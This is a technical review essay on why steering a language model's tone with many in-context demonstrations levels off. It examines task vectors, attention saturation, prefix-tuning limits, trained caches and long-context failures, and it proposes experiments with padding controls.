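The main objection is that researchers create the bottleneck themselves by replacing the demonstrations with one vector. In ordinary use, every token of the reply can attend to all the demonstrations at every layer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed only if it performs nearly as well as the full prompt. The fixed vectors in Kwon and colleagues' tests fall well short of that standard, as do those for most two-way tasks. The best reply to this objection is Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting tasks, but it covered only three pairs of simple tasks with one-token answers, and they acknowledge that more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

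A tone could still be simple enough for the task vector account to hold. If the model averages the style of the example replies, that would explain why three answers worked almost as well without their questions in Zhao and colleagues' tests. It would not explain why the questions mattered with six answers.

An exploratory experiment by Bigelow and colleagues shows that a vector represents a long prompt poorly. They computed contrast vectors from prompts with up to 128 earlier examples of a persona. The vector became much longer after the first example and then grew slowly in most layers. To compare directions alone, they rescaled every vector to the length of the one computed without earlier examples. The rescaled vectors from several examples steered the model less strongly than that vector, although their effect grew slightly with more examples.

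The direction also changed abruptly with the first added example and then moved slowly towards the 128-example direction. The slow movement is consistent with an average settling as examples are added, but averaging doesn't explain the initial loss of strength, and neither do Bigelow and colleagues. One possibility is that vectors from longer prompts also carry other information, such as the format of the conversation. A vector of length 1 with a component of only 0.6 along the persona's direction steers like a vector of length 0.6.

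The full prompts, by contrast, became more effective with more examples. The direction of the extracted vector therefore lacked most of what made the longer prompts stronger. Some of that may be in the vector's length, which the rescaling removed.

Researchers could test whether the vector's length matters by adding a bluntness vector to a model whose prompt already contains so many blunt replies that their effect has levelled off. If the average has settled in the right direction but is too short, this should make the assistant blunter. They would have to add only a moderate amount, because Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong steering pushed the yes/no answers back towards chance, even with long prompts.

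## How much a prompt can change through attention

A task vector only imitates what a prompt does. Demonstrations in an actual prompt influence the reply through attention, so attention itself could cause the plateau. It may lack the capacity, so that no key-value cache the size of the one for 30 blunt replies could make the assistant fully blunt. Or a suitable cache may exist, but the model doesn't compute it when it processes the replies. In the first case, the developer has to change the model's weights. In the second, a better cache of the same size would be enough, and researchers can look for one by training the cache directly.

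### Saturation and dilution

A head's attention weights add up to one, so its output is a weighted average of value vectors. Once demonstrations hold most of the weight, adding similar ones barely changes that average. Suppose a head gives every demonstration the same weight, and gives the rest of the prompt, including the user's new message, as much weight as five demonstrations. N demonstrations then get N/(N + 5) of the total weight. The eleventh demonstration adds 0.02 to that share, while the 101st adds only 0.0004.

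Suppose the log-odds of a blunt reply rise linearly with the share of the head's attention that goes to the demonstrations, from −2 at a share of 0 to 1 at a share of 1. The probability of a blunt reply then levels off at 0.73 as more demonstrations are added, an effect called saturation.

A separate problem, dilution, arises when only one demonstration is relevant to the user's message. If its attention score is 4 higher than each of the others, its weight among N demonstrations is e⁴ / (e⁴ + N − 1), which shrinks as demonstrations are added.

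| Demonstrations | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weight on all demonstrations | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Probability of a blunt reply | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Weight of a single relevant demonstration | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

As blunt examples are added to the prompt, their effect on tone should level off rather than weaken. Every reply carries the tone, so the attention head doesn't have to find a particular one, and an average of 300 blunt replies is still blunt. Dilution is more likely to weaken the effect of exceptions. If one demonstration in 300 shows a gentle reply to someone who has just been bereaved, the head has to find that one when a grieving user writes.

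Dilution also occurs only if relevant examples stay rare as the prompt grows. If a tenth of the demonstrations are relevant and each has the same lead of 4, the relevant ones hold 0.86 of the attention weight whether the prompt contains 10 demonstrations or 1,000. Drawing more bank questions at random adds examples of every label, which may be one reason accuracy on Banking-77 rose for so long.

Neither effect is an absolute limit. With a lead of 8.7 instead of 4, the single relevant demonstration would still get 0.86 of the attention among 1,000 demonstrations. Even when the share saturates, the number of demonstrations, N, can be recovered from it, because the share divided by one minus the share equals N/5. Later layers could in principle use that number to keep raising the log-odds.

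Upasani and colleagues suspect that their plateau on Banking-77 comes from a form of saturation, and that examples also compete for attention in very long prompts. Even if they are right, saturation explains why a curve flattens but not how high it gets. In the example, the limit of 0.73 follows from the assumed log-odds of 1. With log-odds of 4, it would be 0.98. To explain a low plateau, we therefore also need to explain why the demonstrations' values have such a weak effect.

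### What a prompt cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that there are some things no prompt can do. They study prefixes, which can be ordinary text placed before the user's message or trained vectors that correspond to no text. Prefix-tuning freezes the model's weights and trains such vectors for every layer. A trained prefix can do anything demonstrations can, so any limit on prefixes also applies to demonstrations.

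If a head gives a share a of its weight to the prefix, the rest of its output shrinks in proportion:

new weight on token j of the message = old weight × (1 − a)

new output = a × (average value of the prefix) + (1 − a) × old output

Suppose a head in the first layer gives "good" a weight of 0.4 and "weekend" a weight of 0.2 in a message about a cover letter. If demonstrations placed before the message take up 0.9 of the attention, the weights fall to 0.04 and 0.02, but "good" still gets twice as much as "weekend". The demonstrations can only scale down the head's original output and add something to it. Fine-tuning could reverse the order of the two weights, because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys.

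Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences in small transformers. They trained one with a single layer and a single head to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it reached 91 per cent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but a trained prefix of one vector never produced a correct answer. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

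Selecting an existing skill was much easier. Another transformer had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two. Without a prefix, it divided its answers about equally among the four. A one-vector prefix made it perform any one of them with 90 to 98 per cent accuracy. In a deeper model, a 12-vector prefix taught a combination of two skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy. But a 12-vector prefix reached only 1 per cent on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs, while a low-rank adapter with the same number of trained parameters reached 92 per cent.

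A developer who prompts for bluntness is probably selecting a skill the model learned in pretraining, because pretraining data contain plenty of blunt writing. The theorem therefore explains failures on unfamiliar tasks better than it explains a plateau in tone. Petrov and colleagues also expected prompting to fail at translation into a language absent from the model's training data, no matter how many sentence pairs the prompt contains. Gemini 1.5 Pro's steady gains on Bemba don't refute this, since the model was probably trained on some Bemba already.

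The limit on attention patterns is strict only within a single layer. From the second layer on, the prefix has already changed the vectors of the user's message, so attention between those vectors can change too. Petrov and colleagues show that, in a simplified network, the prefix still has a narrower influence on attention than fine-tuning, which can change the matrix that matches queries with keys.

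In large models, such indirect changes can be substantial. *Prefix-Tuning+* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained prefixes greatly altered the attention patterns of Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet still gave poor accuracy. The paper attributes this to competition for attention weight rather than to an inability to change attention patterns. A long prefix crowds out the user's message, while a short one has little effect on a long message. In the example of saturation, 100 demonstrations leave only 0.05 of the weight for the rest of the prompt.

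They therefore took the trained component out of the average and added its output separately. With very small training sets, accuracy on questions about dates was 71.2 per cent with this method and 21.3 per cent with an ordinary trained prefix. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 76.6 and 52.0 per cent. But the new component is more flexible than the prefix of 32 vectors it replaced, so removing the competition for weight may explain only part of the improvement.

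### Why a prefix can still produce any function

A later theorem by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) seems to contradict the limit. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* proves that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function of a vector of fixed length as closely as desired, if the prefix is long enough.

The prefix works like a lookup table. Each of its vectors contains a sample input, which acts as the key, and its desired output, which acts as the value. Given a new input, the attention head puts most weight on the nearest sample inputs, so it returns roughly their outputs. A longer prefix approximates the desired outputs more closely.

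The theorems are compatible because this head uses the user's message only to look up entries in the prefix, so it never has to change its attention over the message. The limit also holds for whatever weights pretraining produces, while the universality result needs weights that the researchers designed. They think training on real data is highly unlikely to produce their full construction for sequences. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) concludes that prompting can in theory express as much as retraining the whole model.

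The required length is another obstacle. For inputs of m + 1 numbers and a permitted error ε, the proof guarantees success with a prefix whose length grows as

(1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²)

The smallest m the theorem covers is 8, for which the exponent is 378. Halving the error then multiplies the prefix length that the theorem guarantees is enough by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. Far shorter prefixes may be enough, since the proof gives only an upper bound, and smoother functions need shorter prefixes. An assistant that is blunt with everyone is close to the simplest case, because a table with one entry could describe it, while a rule about when to be blunt needs more entries.

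Other proofs of limited capacity concern memorising arbitrary data. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples with a shared token that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise, whatever trained prompt it receives. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that the number of trained prompt vectors needed to memorise any dataset can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Using the Bayesian account, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that even the best prompt only conditions a fixed predictor, and that some tasks require changing the weights. Prompting for a familiar tone is unlikely to run into any of these limits.

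### Training the cache on the same demonstrations

Experiments can test capacity more directly than proofs about specially constructed models. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* compares a plain prompt with a trained cache of the same size. Gradient descent adjusts the keys and values that the demonstrations left in the cache, while the model's weights stay fixed. When training on one demonstration, the method hides that demonstration's keys and values so the model can't copy the answer.

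The study also includes test-time training, which Akyürek, Damani and colleagues proposed. For each new task, this method trains temporary low-rank adapters to answer each demonstration when the other demonstrations are in the prompt. The adapted model then answers the real question with all the demonstrations in its prompt.

The researchers used GPT-2 for 26 language tasks, such as sentiment analysis. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights for MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (23 kinds of difficult reasoning task) and ARC (puzzles with coloured grids). The prompts contained 16 demonstrations for the language tasks and MMLU, 10 for BIG-Bench Hard and usually fewer than four for ARC.

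| Accuracy (%) | Language tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Same-sized cache, trained from random tokens | 41.1 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 20.5 |
| Same-sized cache, trained from the demonstrations | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| Test-time training | 44.1 | 43.6 | 57.8 | 23.8 |
| Test-time training, then a trained cache | 47.6 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 25.8 |

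The cache trained from the demonstrations scored higher than the plain prompt on all four benchmarks with no extra keys or values, so cache size did not limit the prompt's performance. Temporary weights gave almost the same scores as a trained cache. The cache that started from random tokens did worse, and on MMLU it scored below the plain prompt. The model's own processing of the demonstrations therefore gives training a valuable starting point, but training can still improve on it a lot.

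The advantage also holds in larger models. On BIG-Bench Hard, the trained cache scored 3.2 to 6.1 points higher than the plain prompt across five models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

A further test used the chat version of Llama-3-8B and the eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks for which 100 demonstrations fit into its context window of 8,000 tokens. The curves resemble the contrast between prompting and fine-tuning in behaviour:

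| Accuracy (%) | 25 demonstrations | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 48.7 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| Trained cache, 3 passes | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Trained cache, 10 passes | 52.6 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Trained cache, 40 passes | 54.9 | 59.8 | 62.6 |

The later demonstrations contained useful information, since the trained caches improved with them even though the plain prompt got slightly worse. Extra training steps don't fully explain the gain. Ten passes over 100 demonstrations (1,000 examples processed) gave 57.5 per cent, while 60 passes over 25 demonstrations (1,500 examples) gave 55.3. The larger set also came with a larger cache, but in the main experiment, enlarging a cache that started from random tokens raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard by only 0.1 points.

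With only three passes, the trained cache also levelled off at about 50 demonstrations. On these tasks, the plain prompt seems to lack repeated correction of measured errors, which both cache training and fine-tuning provide.

The researchers also trained only the values, keeping the model's original keys, and most of the improvement remained. This suggests that the plain prompt was probably limited in these tasks mainly by the content of its values, rather than by attention going to the wrong demonstrations. The evidence is indirect because new values in one layer also change the queries in later layers.

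### Whether ordinary text could produce a better cache

If a trained cache beats the plain prompt, the size of the cache isn't what limits the prompt. But a trained cache can contain vectors that no text would produce, so the result doesn't prove that the model could have extracted as much from the unmodified demonstrations.

Trained vectors can make a model produce more distinct completions than real tokens can. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens alone, it produced 24,426 different completions. When they replaced the token with a single trained vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and their search wasn't exhaustive.

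Another version of context tuning is closer to prompting with text. It trains only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the frozen model computes all the keys and values from them. This version scored 56.3 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard and 22.5 on ARC, close to the fully trained cache. So the model's own layers can produce a much better cache than they do from the original demonstrations, although the trained input vectors still don't correspond to real words. The gains from training models on many-shot prompts suggest that a model can also learn to make better use of real text.

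### Small caches for long documents

If a much smaller cache can replace a long prompt, the original cache has unused capacity. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues trained such caches for documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. They had a model write questions and answers about sections of each document, then trained the cache so that the model's token probabilities matched those it gives with the relevant section in its prompt.

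With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, the trained cache matched the full prompt while using up to 10 times less memory on questions about medical records and up to 100 times less on QASPER, another set of questions about long documents. Another trained cache compressed a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written sources, for a model with 8 billion weights and a window of 128,000 tokens. The model's translations scored 11 points higher with this cache than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with reference translations.

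The comparison is less direct than in context tuning, because the caches were trained on large amounts of generated conversation. Producing one cache took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors. How a cache is trained can matter more than its size. Training on the document's text alone let the model recite it almost perfectly from a cache 107 times smaller, but the model answered other kinds of questions badly.

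Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared caches with low-rank adapters that used the same amount of memory. On the Kalamang task, the cache scored 4.5 points higher. Enlarging the adapters lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent, while enlarging the cache lowered it only to 54.3.

Petrov and colleagues found the opposite in their counting task, as did Wang, Chen and colleagues with small training sets. The tasks differ, but so do the starting points. On the medical records, a cache reached 29.9 per cent when it started from random numbers, 51.3 from random real tokens, and 55.3 from the opening of the document. In the context tuning study, a 32-vector prefix scored 10.2 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard when it started from random numbers and 52.7 from real tokens. Some of the poor results for prefixes may therefore reflect bad starting points rather than a limit of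 attention.

### A test for behaviour

These experiments measured accuracy, loss or overlap with reference answers, not persona or tone. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) applies trained prefixes to reasoning, which is also an ability. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran the test closest to behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 examples of good replies and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Low-rank adapters raised the rate by 0.49 points and the team's new component raised it by 0.76, but the comparison didn't include plain prompts or ordinary trained prefixes.

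The same method would work for bluntness. Researchers could start with 30 blunt replies, whose effect has levelled off at, say, blunt answers 60 per cent of the time, and train the cache on those same replies. They would have to train it to produce the developer's replies, as context tuning does. If they instead trained it to imitate the prompted model, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did, it would learn to be blunt only 60 per cent of the time.

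They could then train a cache of the same size on 300 replies and test both caches on messages unlike the examples, such as medical questions. If bluntness rose to 95 per cent, the original plateau could not have come from a lack of capacity. If it stayed at 60 per cent while fine-tuning on the same replies reached 95 per cent, that would be good evidence that attention limits how much a prompt can change behaviour.

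## Failures to use long prompts

Even if attention can make an assistant fully blunt, a model may handle long prompts badly. Each added demonstration would then give more evidence of the desired tone but also make the prompt harder to use. Three failures could cause this. A model may miss a fact because of its position in the prompt, or because the question words it differently. It may also find the fact and still answer worse than it would after a short prompt.

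### Position, wording and length

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed that the position of information in a prompt affects how well models use it. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models usually did best when it came first or last. When it was in the middle of 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents. This failure should matter less for copying a tone than for finding a fact, because a prompt full of blunt replies always has some at the beginning and end.

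In many tests of whether a model can find a fact in a long prompt, the question shares words with the sentence that answers it, so the model can find it by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed these shared words. For example, their text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks who has been to Dresden. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7 per cent on very short prompts, 31.9 at 8,000 tokens and 14.2 at 32,000, a quarter of its context window. GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens.

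Small open models still have this weakness. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score on the same test fell from 30.6 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 per cent at 32,000. When examples steer a model, differences in wording should matter mostly for exceptions. For example, a new message about "Dad's funeral" may share no words with the one demonstration of a gentle reply to a bereaved user.

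Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested both whether a model could find facts in a long prompt and whether it could use them. They put the facts for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. When they lengthened 1,000 exam questions to 30,000 tokens with unrelated essays, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of the questions perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2 points lower than with the short versions.

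They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the text in the short prompt, but with a larger gap between the facts and the question. The table gives the Llama model's accuracy in per cent for different amounts of masked filler.

| Task | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
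| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 7.3 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so dilution of attention can't explain these losses. Du and colleagues suspect the cause is a bias towards certain positions in a text, which models acquire in training. The Llama model still lost up to 20 points when they put the spaces first and the facts directly before the question, so distance from the question is not the whole problem.

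Larger commercial models of the time were mostly steadier. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. But a Claude model lost 67.6 points on the exam questions.

### How the strongest models score in late 2026

The best models have improved quickly at finding things in long prompts. In a common test, the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, a long conversation contains eight replies to near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce one of them, such as the third poem about the same animal. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, lists scores of 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 24.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at or near one million tokens.

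Six months later, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 100 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent between 512,000 and one million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, said in a post also titled *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long prompts.

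Longer prompts still lower scores on tests that require more than finding a passage. GraphWalks fills the prompt with the links of a network. In one version, the model must identify the points that are a certain number of steps from a starting point. According to the website Agentpedia, which draws on Anthropic's report, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this version with prompts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with one million. When it only had to identify the points that link directly to a given point, it scored 97.5 with one million tokens.

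None of these tests measures tone or persona, but they make it easier to check whether trouble with long prompts causes the plateau in behaviour. If it does, GPT-6 Astra should level off far later than the 2024 models with 7 and 8 billion weights that supply most of the evidence. In the persona tests by Miehling and colleagues, more advanced models generally levelled off sooner, which suggests the opposite, although those prompts were short.

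### Where the plateau begins, counted in tokens

If prompt length causes the levelling off, behaviour should eventually get worse instead of staying flat. Steering should also start to fail at roughly the same number of tokens in a given model, whether the prompt contains 20 long demonstrations or 500 short ones.

Dividing each context window in Zhao and colleagues' experiment by the number of examples that fit into it gives roughly 640 tokens per example for Mistral and 510 to 640 for Llama. At 640 tokens per example, a plateau that begins after 10 to 30 examples corresponds to roughly 6,000 to 19,000 tokens, or at most 15 per cent of Llama's window.

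A prompt can fit well within the context window and still be long enough to hurt performance. In the experiments with filler, the Llama model had already lost 16 points on exam questions and 22 on code at 7,500 tokens. Instruction following, however, stayed roughly flat from 30 to 100 examples, or about 19,000 to 64,000 tokens. Length could explain this only if the benefit of each new example canceled the harm from its added tokens over the whole range, which is possible but would be a coincidence.

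The slight fall in Llama's score past 100 examples fits the account better. By the same estimate, it begins at 51,000 to 64,000 tokens. A repetition penalty may also have contributed. To stop base models from repeating themselves, the researchers applied a penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens that have already occurred less likely to be picked. Some widely used software also counts the tokens in the prompt. If theirs did, 250 long examples would have penalised far more of the ordinary words in a good answer than three examples. Rerunning the longest prompts without the penalty would show whether it matters.

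In other experiments, the plateau starts at very different prompt lengths. Upasani and colleagues report that 5,390 bank questions filled 128,000 tokens and 32 worked solutions to science questions took 14,700. The table's figure for personas is based on an assumed 30 tokens for each statement and its yes/no answer. All the token counts are estimates.

| What the demonstrations show | Examples when the curve flattens | Estimated tokens |
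|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to science questions | 4 | 1,800 |
| Yes/no answers that fit a persona | 128 or fewer | under 4,000 |
| Helpful answers to varied requests | 10 to 30 | 6,000 to 19,000 |
| Sorting bank questions into 77 types | 3,850 | 91,000 |

The persona curves flatten because they reach the maximum score, so they are little evidence of a failure to use long prompts. The other rows are evidence against a fixed token limit. The 70-billion-weight model in the science test levelled off at about a fiftieth of the prompt length at which an 8-billion-weight model levelled off on bank questions.

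The comparison between helpful answers and bank questions is more direct, because both involve Llama-3.1-8B. The chat version kept improving at sorting bank questions well past the prompt length at which the base version stopped improving at following instructions. The base version did much worse than the chat version on the bank questions, but its accuracy still rose from 33.9 to 35.9 per cent between 3,850 and 5,390 demonstrations, when the prompt was nearly full. Because the base version still gained a little from the last 35,000 tokens of bank questions, it can probably still make some use of a 19,000-token prompt.

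### The order and choice of examples

If models neglect the middle of a long prompt, the order of the examples should matter more as the prompt grows. Upasani and colleagues tested ten random orders of the bank questions at each prompt length, and accuracy varied by 2 to 3 per cent. They also changed which examples they used between runs, so order alone probably accounts for less than that.

The order of examples can also matter a great deal in very short prompts, where length can't be the cause. Xie and colleagues found this in small transformers. As prompts got longer, Chung and colleagues saw the effect of order grow only for reasoning tasks.

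For behaviour, the variation between Zhao and colleagues' runs gives a rough upper limit on the effect of example order, because each run changed both the examples and their order. Going from three examples to 50, the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 1.3 to 0.7 points for Mistral and rose from 0.6 to 0.8 for Llama. Three runs per setting is very few, but there is no sign that longer prompts made example order matter more.

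In one version of the experiment, they inserted the random examples before the three hand-picked URIAL ones, so the hand-picked examples were always in the best position, directly before the new question. The scores rose and levelled off in much the same way as in the version without the hand-picked ones, so poor placement of the useful examples probably didn't cause the plateau.

A drop in accuracy caused by the choice of examples can look like a failure to use a long prompt. When Upasani and colleagues chose the most similar bank questions within each of the 77 types, accuracy fell from 83.4 per cent with one example per type to 67.4 per cent with 70 per type. But when they drew the same total of 5,390 examples at random, without balancing the types, the model scored 82.3 per cent. The two 5,390-example prompts were about equally long, so length can't account for the 15-point difference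 between them.

The researchers blame redundancy, because requiring 70 examples of each type fills the prompt with near-repeats. The order of examples might also contribute if the balanced prompts grouped them by type, since grouping examples by label greatly hurt performance in the earlier study with Llama-2.

### What happens when text is removed

If a long prompt lowers a model's accuracy, shortening the prompt should raise it again. Du and colleagues had Mistral first recite the facts it needed and then solve the problem from that recitation alone. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent when the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of filler essays, and from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent when it included none. Reciting the facts therefore helps a little by itself, but most of the gain with the long prompt came from removing the filler.

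A prompt's content matters as much as its length. In *UNREAL* (2026), models that read only selected passages did better on a set of long-document tasks than models that read everything. Passages that a search had picked as related to the question but that didn't contain the answer did more harm than random ones. In the tests of small Qwen models, crude shortening by an automatic prompt-compression tool lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one question-answering task from 86.4 to 56.2 per cent at 4,000 tokens.

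A prompt of blunt replies contains little irrelevant text to remove, since even a reply on an unrelated subject shows the tone. The closest evidence is that four well-chosen examples matched the best score that Zhao and colleagues got from any number of random ones. A developer could therefore drop most of a long prompt without lowering the score. But if the extra tokens were holding the score down, as the length account implies, the short prompt should have clearly beaten the long one.

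### The padding control

Adding demonstrations also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep the examples fixed and add neutral text. At 60 tokens per blunt pair, the control for a prompt with 300 pairs is a prompt with 30 pairs and 16,200 tokens of padding, so both are 18,000 tokens long. The invented percentages below show how often the assistant might reply bluntly under three explanations.

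| Explanation | 30 pairs | 30 pairs with padding | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length does no harm and extra pairs do no good | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Length does harm and extra pairs make up for it | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Length does harm and extra pairs do no good | 60% | 45% | 45% |

Bluntness stays at 60 per cent in both the first and second rows, so a curve of bluntness against the number of examples would look the same for both. Testing the padded prompt as well separates the two cases. In the second case, the extra demonstrations are useful, and a model that handled length better would keep getting blunter.

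If the padding consists of essays or polite conversations, the model might become less blunt because it imitates their tone. Blank spaces avoid this, but thousands of them in a row are unlike ordinary text. Masked tokens have no content that the model can use, yet they lowered the Llama model's score on the code-writing task by 50 points, while the same number of spaces lowered it by only 19.4. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of padding, and place it both before the demonstrations and between them and the user's message.

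Du and colleagues ran nearly this control with mathematics, exam questions and code. The drops in performance they found may overstate the danger for steering, because one wrong number makes a sum wrong, whereas an assistant can be blunt without recalling any particular demonstration. A good test for behaviour would include a small model known to do worse with long prompts and a stronger model that handles them well. If padding made only the small model less blunt, but both models stopped getting blunter after 30 pairs, length could not be the main reason for the stronger model's plateau.
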